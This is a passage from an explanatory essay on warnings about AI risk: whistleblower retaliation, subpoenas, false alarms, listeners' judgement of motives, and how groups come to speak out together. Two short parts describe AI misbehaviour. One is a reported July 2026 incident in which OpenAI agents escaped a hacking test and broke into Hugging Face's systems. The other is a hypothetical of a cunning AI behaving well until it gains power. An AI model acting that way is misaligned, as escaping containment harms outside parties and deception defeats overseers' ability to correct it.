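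Small gaps in legal definitions can defeat many whistleblowers' claims. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and Patrick Leahy, who helped write the act, that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. The department dismissed many of them because it had decided that the employee worked for a private subsidiary and so wasn't covered.

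Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of her report, unless the company can show otherwise. That presumption would have helped the OpenAI executive if she had made a protected report. Like any rule that makes retaliation easier to prove, it would also protect some people who did not suffer retaliation, such as an employee who expected to be fired for poor work and filed a complaint first.

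Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who goes straight to the public, which the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted to be able to do as a last resort. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce them again.

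### Subpoenas for OpenAI's critics

AI companies can't fire outsiders for criticising them, but those critics can still face legal costs. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

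OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing it for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. One recipient was Encode, a group that campaigned for SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy arrived with the papers, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Calvin said no such documents existed.

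Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, however, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors, and that sending a deputy was standard procedure, according to The Decoder. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to fit it with other standards. Encode had also filed a court brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was paying for it.

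That explanation fits some of the demands better than others. Calvin said OpenAI also asked for his private messages about SB 53, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees. Those messages had much less to do with Musk. The San Francisco Foundation received its subpoena after leading a petition asking California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, but a subpoena is expensive for a small group whatever the motive. The Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI, said insurers had refused to cover it after reading about its subpoena.

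When Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly to Calvin's account, he began, "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", and went on to say that the company's conduct did not seem great. He kept his job, and OpenAI later made him its chief futurist. The punishment he feared apparently never came, which fits Morrison and Milliken's theory that employees can overestimate the danger of speaking up.

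### Campaign money

Legislators who act on warnings about AI can face well-funded opposition at the next election. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress and had sponsored a state bill on frontier AI safety.

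Leading the Future argued for a single national policy instead of different rules in each state. Supporters of stricter rules also received industry money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections and those favouring safety did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). This may make legislators less afraid to sponsor AI bills. But Transformer also judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results mostly show that donors got less for their money than they had hoped. We can't tell from the results how many legislators had already dropped a bill to avoid becoming a target.

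### Losing access

An adviser may soften her criticism of a company or government because she wants it to keep consulting her. She could resign in protest, but someone more compliant may replace her. If she stays, she has to decide how much she can say before her advice is no longer welcome.

In *Strange Stability* (2026), the Harvard historian of science Benjamin Wilson writes that many experts during the Cold War advised the government, argued for arms control in public and worked privately for weapons manufacturers. The policy that paid for much of their research, which Wilson calls "development without deployment", allowed an expert to oppose deploying a weapon while earning money from research on it.

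In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an influential article against missile defences in *Scientific American*. According to a review by Matias (2026), also titled *Strange Stability*, their first draft had supported such defences, and they came to oppose them after "assertive hand-holding" by the magazine. Younger scientists saw the two men as models of independent experts, without knowing that both had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

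Bethe and Garwin opposed a major weapon and kept their contracts, so their article doesn't show that critics lose access. Perhaps they were too useful to drop, or their criticism didn't extend to the wider research programme. Matias thinks the media's idea of a whistleblower can even help insiders keep profiting from an industry they criticise only mildly. But a history of influential advisers will include few people who lost their influence early, so it can't show how often that happened.

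In 1970, while serving on President Nixon's science advisory committee, Garwin testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted to build. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. He had other reasons to dislike it, but all its members lost their access to him, including those who had kept quiet.

Some outside AI researchers are in a similar position because they depend on companies to let them test unreleased models. They may discover that a company has published only its best results or designed a test to make a model look less capable. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill would not clearly protect these researchers, because they work for neither the company nor one of its paid contractors. Even if it did, it would be hard to make a company invite a critic back. Matias wants stable jobs for independent evaluators and admits that this is also an argument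 about who should get paid.

### The argument about China

A government or company can accept that AI is dangerous and still reject a warning by arguing that slowing down would let China take the lead. This argument makes the person who gave the warning seem naive, or even disloyal, without showing that she is wrong about the danger.

The strongest version of the argument is about safety as well as power. If a careful developer slows down and a careless one overtakes it, the world may end up in more danger. Suppose a leading company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it races and a 4% chance if it takes more time, while its rival has a 20% chance. If slowing down gives the rival a 50% chance of overtaking it, the overall risk rises from 10% to 12%. If the rival's chance of overtaking is only 25%, the risk falls to 8%.

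With these invented figures, slowing down is safer as long as the rival's chance of overtaking is below 37.5%. The case for racing depends on how close the rival is and how much more reckless it would be. The case is stronger if a rival's victory would be terrible even without an accident, for instance if a dictatorship could use advanced AI to dominate other countries. It is weaker if the rival would slow down too, or if racing makes both sides more reckless.

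Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 before any of his equity had vested, made the last of these objections. He told Axios, in *Scoop*, that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on. Another objection is that if nobody can control a superintelligent AI, the country that builds it first gains nothing by winning.

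A race can also continue after its original justification is gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to leave. By Rotblat's account, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, a file that accused Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Rotblat had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Most of them stayed. Some hoped that the bomb would end the war with Japan, which may have been reason enough to continue without a German rival.

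Governments can also punish a company that limits military uses of its technology. In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, arguing that AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

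The department said it had no plans for either use, but that it could not let a supplier veto lawful military decisions. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures and found that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel order. The government was penalising a company for the terms it put on a contract, rather than for warning that AI might be catastrophic. Still, other companies could see that they might lose government business by taking a position on safety.

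### How often whistleblowers are punished

Estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation vary widely. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), a Merit Systems Protection Board survey of US federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

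These figures describe different people. The federal survey includes minor complaints that a manager could fix quietly, whereas a large fraud can ruin executives and destroy a company. An employee who publicly accuses a frontier AI company of endangering the world is probably closer to someone who exposes a large fraud, but too few cases have been documented to calculate a rate for AI. Both figures also rely on what whistleblowers reported, and some may have blamed retaliation for a dismissal that had another cause.

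Even a perfect count of how many speakers were punished can understate the risk of speaking, because it leaves out the people who stayed silent. Suppose 100 employees at a company are worried about a product. Half have tolerant managers and would face a 10% chance of punishment for speaking, and half have hostile managers and would face an 80% chance. If 40 of the first group speak but only five of the second, about eight of the 45 speakers would be punished, or 18%. The average risk across all 100 employees is 45%. If the hostile managers became so frightening that nobody under them spoke, the recorded rate would fall to 10%.

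The documented AI cases have the same bias. Kokotajlo's case became public because he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement and could afford to risk losing his equity. A colleague with the same worries who signed and kept quiet would not appear in any count of retaliation, because OpenAI would have no reason to punish her.

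## How listeners judge a warning: false alarms, motives and track records

Most people who hear a warning about a technology can't check it themselves. They can look at how often similar warnings have been wrong, or ask what the speaker has to gain. Both methods can mislead them, because a good policy for issuing warnings may produce mostly false alarms, and someone with a selfish motive may be telling the truth.

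### Why sensible precautions often look mistaken

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and fully prevents a harm that would cost $50. Someone who takes it after every warning saves money on average if more than one warning in 50 is right. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the harm, which is 2% in this example.

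If a $1 precaution would prevent a $50 loss, acting on a warning breaks even when the warning has a 2% chance of being right. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 alarms are false. Someone who acted only on warnings with a 10% chance of being right would still be wrong nine times out of ten, but would on average save $5 for every $1 spent.

Listeners also need many warnings to tell a careful forecaster from an alarmist. If 50 independent warnings each have a 2% chance of coming true, there is a 36% chance that none will. If the forecaster had put each one at 10% and none came true, listeners would have good reason to think she was exaggerating, because her estimates implied only about a 0.5% chance of that result.

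Even a precaution that works can look like a mistake, because nobody sees the harm it prevented. In June 2026 officials in Wellington, New Zealand, declared an emergency and evacuated hundreds of people before a storm swell. One buoy recorded a wave of around 10 metres, but the swell did little damage on shore, and people asked whether the officials had overreacted. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) recommend that officials publish a review after each event to explain what they knew and why they acted.

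A danger must be more likely to justify a precaution that is expensive or works badly. If the precaution cost 30 instead of 1, the danger would have to be at least 60% likely. If it cost 1 but prevented only half of the harm, the threshold would double to 4%. Some precautions also cause harm, which counts as part of their cost.

The calculation is least useful when nobody can estimate the probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone could justify a very expensive precaution by describing a large enough catastrophe. Listeners need a reason from outside the calculation to think the probability is one in ten rather than one in a billion.

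### How many alleged false alarms were false?

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied regulators' alleged overreactions in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the 2013 volume of *Late lessons*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as real false alarms.

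They accepted a case if a government had regulated the suspected danger and later evidence showed with "high confidence", which they defined as at least 67%, that the danger was not real. They sorted the cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
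| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu, the US government's reluctance to let companies kill germs in food with radiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

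Hansen and Tickner's count can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, because it measures how many accusations of overreaction they accepted, not how many precautions were unnecessary. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of works rather than a random sample of regulations.

The result also depends heavily on the 32 uncertain cases. The study classed four of the other 32, or one in eight, as false alarms and the rest as real risks. If all the uncertain dangers turned out not to be real, 36 of the 64 cases, more than half, would be false alarms.

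An earlier version of the study appeared as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that it labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The 2013 list of real risks includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the sorting is partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could repeat it.

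Counting only the false alarms on which a government acted leaves out some harmful ones. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors suggested, based on a study of 12 children, that the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link. Governments kept recommending the vaccine, so the definition excludes this case, but many British parents refused the vaccine and left their children unprotected against measles.

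The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme shows that a reasonable decision can lead to a false alarm. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to produce enough vaccine for the whole population. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the country about $7 billion. If the vaccine would prevent another pandemic as costly, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of one was more than 2%.

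The flu never returned. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and by mid-December the authorities had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Lawsuits roughly doubled the government's direct costs.

People who accepted the warning as credible still had to decide which precaution to take. A member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have avoided the side effects. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed the idea during a break and rejected it, fearing that people would die while the vaccine was being distributed. They may have been right, but the full committee never properly debated the option.

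### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Officials often worry that people who hear too many false alarms will ignore a real one. Researchers have studied this most closely for American tornado warnings, about 75% of which are false.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

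Survey results are less consistent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action after a warning. Most people had little idea what the rate was and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take action.

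Other surveys found the opposite when they looked at how accurate people believed warnings to be. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to respond to future ones. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Kyushu, Japan, found that those who believed false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. As in the American survey, their beliefs were unrelated to the actual local rate.

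The casualty figures are the most worrying evidence because they measure deaths, whereas surveys depend on what people remember or say they would do. But places with many false alarms may also have weaker houses or tornadoes that are harder to see coming, and statistical adjustment can't remove every such difference. False alarms probably do some damage, but how much is unclear.

Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more real threats. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the share of warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters caught fell from 75% to 58%. If each warning covers one tornado, there were about 67 fewer false alarms for every 100 tornadoes, but 17 more tornadoes without a warning. The change did more harm than good if missing a tornado is more than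 about four times as harmful as a false alarm, unless the false alarms were making people ignore the true ones.

Telling people how uncertain a warning is may help more than reducing false alarms. A University of Washington experiment tested how false alarms affected people's willingness to take precautions against bad weather. PreventionWeb describes the results as evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, but Lim and colleagues point out that lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. People made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. Eaves and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that people generally keep responding after false alarms if they understand the basis for the warnings.

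All of this is hard to apply to warnings about AI. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and a family in Alabama may hear dozens of them. A warning that AI could cause human extinction has no such deadline. If the extinction happens, nobody will survive to record that the warning was right, so the track record of extinction warnings can only contain failures. Listeners therefore have to judge the people giving these warnings by their smaller predictions.

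### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

The best-known alleged false alarm about AI concerns GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI instead published a version about 8% of the size. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

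Critics objected to both OpenAI's warning and the way the company gave it. The EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before researchers could, and had published a list of possible dangers instead of a proper risk assessment. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Some academics accused the company of withholding the model to get publicity, a charge that Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai discussed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). Others approved, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that safe progress required researchers to consider how people might misuse a model before releasing it.

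OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and no wave of fake news from GPT-2 followed the full release.

The warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm, but the precaution did little harm, because it delayed a research tool by nine months and other groups were free to build their own. OpenAI was also warning about what language models in general would make possible, and that prediction was more accurate. In May 2024 the company reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations using its newer models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience.

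Anyone whose warning has not come true can claim to have been early, so it helps if they say in advance when they will reconsider. OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did. It also said what it was watching for, including evidence of misuse and whether other groups could build similar models. Few people who warn about larger dangers from AI have given listeners anything as easy to check.

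### Suspicion about motives

Saying that a product is too dangerous to release also suggests that it is powerful. Some critics therefore treat AI companies' warnings as advertising, which fits Lee Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype". Others suspect that the companies want safety rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

These suspicions returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

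The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport was appalled that people could say this and carry on working. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that the danger came from a narrow class of AI agents that run for days without supervision, have hacking tools and face few restrictions. He thought the companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost none of their projected revenue, so he guessed that their motive was ideological and that they saw themselves as prophets of a superintelligence that would either save the world or destroy it.

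One of Newport's readers offered the commercial explanation that the big companies were spreading fear so that governments would make it harder for others to compete. Another replied that building advanced AI was already so expensive that regulation would add little. A third pointed out that a start-up can buy computing power but may struggle to pay for a specialised legal department.

Newport's explanation is very different from the accusation that the warnings are advertising. If Anthropic's employees are true believers, they mean what they say, and the question is whether they are right. Newport thinks they are mostly wrong, because he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He would need to make this argument about the technology whatever their motives were.

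A suspicious motive is a reason to give a warning less weight, but not a reason to think the danger is less likely than before. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, her estimate should stay at 10%. Suppose instead that the warning comes from an employee who loses money by speaking, and who would speak 20% of the time if the danger was real but only 2% of the time if it wasn't. The listener should then raise her estimate to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a warning deserves more attention when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it.

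Coxon gave up all his equity by resigning before any of it had vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, since sincere people often misjudge the future.

Listeners can also look at what people said before they had a product to sell. In a blog post in February 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He can't have written that to advertise ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet, although a sincere belief can later become commercially useful.

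Listeners can also judge a company's motives by the rules it supports. A company that wanted to exclude competitors would ask for rules that burden small firms and resist any that restrict its own plans. OpenAI's record is mixed. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, and the following month *Time* reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which a company trying to keep out start-ups would be unlikely to choose, because the law's heavier duties apply only to large developers.

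Internal documents would be more revealing than any of this. Tobacco companies' memos showed that they had privately accepted what they publicly disputed. If AI executives' private estimates of the danger were much lower than their public ones, the charge that their warnings are advertising would be hard to rebut. If the private estimates were the same or higher, the charge would be wrong, though people could still ask why the companies were continuing to develop AI.

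Critics of the industry also have motives. Groups that warn about extinction raise money from donors who fear it, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a book to sell, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had one too, *AI Snake Oil* (2024). Almost everyone who has studied the subject closely enough to be worth hearing has something to gain from it, so listeners eventually have to consider the arguments.

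### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against drastic precautions in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to bring factories much benefit because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. They expect AI to spread just as gradually, which would give people decades to notice and correct problems.

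Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that businesses won't give an AI system important responsibilities until it has proved reliable at smaller tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A more cunning system might behave well until it had enough power to do as it liked. They treat such deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help people detect it.

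They call the risk that AI will pursue unintended goals with catastrophic results "speculative", because the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because no amount of measurement now would settle it.

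A speculative risk can still be worth acting on. Astronomers kept measuring YR4's orbit because a 2% chance of impact was serious, and they had seven years before the possible impact. The comparison is a good argument for doing research on AI before taking drastic action, as long as the research can produce an answer in time, but nobody knows how long AI researchers have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities is harder to answer. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, so the threshold calculation lacks one of its main inputs. Governments still have to decide what to do, and a government that does nothing acts as if the risk were below the threshold.

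Narayanan and Kapoor would start with measures that help whether or not the risk is real, such as incident reporting, stronger cyber defences and legal protection for whistleblowers. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies because that would concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it. They think this restriction could make a catastrophe more likely.

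Events since 2025 have challenged some of these arguments more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which suggests that agents can be both effective and dangerous. But the break-in did not begin in ordinary use, and Newport notes that OpenAI had recently checked tens of millions of records from coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. AI's rapid progress in mathematics is not strong evidence against the essay either, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption rather than slow invention.

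In a 2013 law review article, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer observed that people had panicked about one new medium after another, from comic books to video games and the internet, and had then adapted. He blamed the panics on nostalgia, news outlets that profit from fear, and interest groups that exploit it. He thought education and adaptation usually worked better than restricting a technology in advance.

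Thierer chose mostly alarms that he thinks were exaggerated, so his examples, like those in the first *Late lessons* volume, can't show how often warnings are right. His cases also mostly concern media, whose effects tend to be gradual. Asbestos and leaded petrol were new technologies too, and people did not adapt to them. Judging AI by earlier technologies requires deciding which of these it resembles, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that choice.

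The same technology can attract both exaggerated fears and serious ones. Thierer treated the fear of sexual predators on social networking sites as a panic. Concern about children's mental health has since become much more prominent, and in December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from having accounts on the main platforms. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the sites do.

### How audiences respond

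Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which they found more concerning throughout.

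This is good evidence that one worry does not simply replace another in people's minds. But participants could worry about both as much as they liked, while a legislature has limited time and a newspaper has limited space. Warnings about extinction might still draw lawmakers' attention away from discrimination, and a survey of individual readers can't rule that out.

A longer warning can change people's estimates of the danger, at least briefly. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

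The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80% and the median only had to move up one range.

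Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, although they had heard the arguments for only about an hour.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and its starting estimate was ten times the 5% median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people present, including 40 who filled in only the first survey. Those who answered both surveys may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped write the study.

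Even without these problems, the results would show that the talk was persuasive, not that it was correct. A skilled speaker might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear either Soares or a sceptic, and asking both groups again several months later.

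## How people begin to speak together

A company can dismiss one worried engineer more easily than it can dismiss 200. But someone usually has to speak first, and that person takes the greatest risk. Whether a worried group stays silent therefore depends on how worried its members are and how many others each of them wants to hear from before speaking.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) precisely defines the thresholds that Katja Grace uses to explain how concern spreads. A person reaches her threshold when enough others have acted that the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks.

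Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will join a single rioter, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the next joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will follow a single rioter, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

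A small change can matter just as much in a more realistic crowd. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the riot stops at about six people when the standard deviation is 12.2, but nearly everyone joins when it is 12.3.

When only one person at a company of 100 voices criticism, neither outsiders nor employees can tell whether the other 99 are content or whether many of them are waiting for one more person to speak.

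Real groups may be less sensitive to small differences in people's thresholds than Granovetter's model suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior reduces this sensitivity. If people sometimes act before enough others have acted to meet their threshold, one of them may bridge a gap that would otherwise stop the process.

### Preference falsification

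People who are waiting for others to speak may also say things they don't believe. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) called this preference falsification, or publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of going against what they think.

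This trade-off determines a person's threshold. Suppose an employee loses 3 points of self-respect by pretending that her company's plans are safe. The penalty for criticising them alone is 10 points, and it falls by one point for each colleague who has already spoken. She will speak once eight colleagues have, because the penalty is then only 2 points. If a new law cut the penalty for speaking alone to 8 points, she would need only six colleagues to speak first, even though her opinion of the plans had not changed.

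Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

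The Iranian Revolution looked inevitable afterwards. Once it was safe to complain about the Shah, people revealed grievances they had hidden, and historians could use them to explain his fall. The same could happen after a technological disaster, when employees who had said nothing say that everyone knew about the danger. Some of them will have known, but others may be exaggerating how worried they were.

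Kuran's theory is much better at explaining a sudden change than at predicting one. A population hiding its anger looks the same from outside as one that is fairly content, so silence is not evidence that a revolt is coming.

### Cashman's private list

Telling people that others agree with them can end pluralistic ignorance, but they may still stay silent. Everyone in an office may know that most colleagues oppose a policy, yet nobody may want to be the first to sign a letter against it.

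In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, Matthew Cashman (2026) gives an example in which one employee has already signed a public letter against a policy. Four others agree with the letter, but would feel safe signing only if it had at least 2, 3, 5 and 5 names respectively, counting their own.

With one name already on the letter, the employee who needs two names, counting their own, signs next. The employee who needs three then signs, bringing the total to three. The remaining two each need five names, and either of them signing alone would bring the total only to four, so neither signs. If they signed together, the letter would have five names, which is enough for everyone.

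Two people could agree to sign at noon, but one might lose her nerve and leave the other exposed. Cashman proposes that someone collect signatures privately and publish them only when there are enough. If too few people sign, whoever holds the list destroys it without revealing any names. He calls this a social assurance contract. It adapts an idea from crowdfunding, in which backers get their money back if a project misses its target.

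Cashman proves that, in this example, public signing alone cannot get past three names and guarantee that nobody is ever exposed on a list with fewer names than she needs. Someone has to hold the missing signatures privately before publishing them. Once all five names are published, public signing can resume, and a colleague who needs six names can add hers.

A private list removes the risk that others won't sign, but introduces the risk of a leak. If each of the last two employees is 90% likely to keep her promise to sign at noon, each faces a 10% chance of signing without the other. A private list would be safer for them if the chance of a harmful leak were below 10%.

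In a large group, a public call to action can work well without a list. If 100 people each have an independent 70% chance of following through, fewer than 60 will do so only about 1% of the time. But a threat from their employer on the morning of the action could frighten many of them at once, which would invalidate the calculation.

Signers also have to trust whoever holds the list. An employer could set up a fake contract to collect the names of its critics. Cashman suggests encrypting the signatures and dividing the key among several people, so none of them can read the list alone. This doesn't protect an employee if her manager sees her visit the website, or if she invites a colleague to sign and the colleague reports her.

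Someone might also sign in bad faith and withdraw as soon as the names appear. In a companion paper, *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026), Cashman recommends collecting extra signatures to allow for this. If 200 signers would be safe and no more than 20 are likely to withdraw, the list should require 220.

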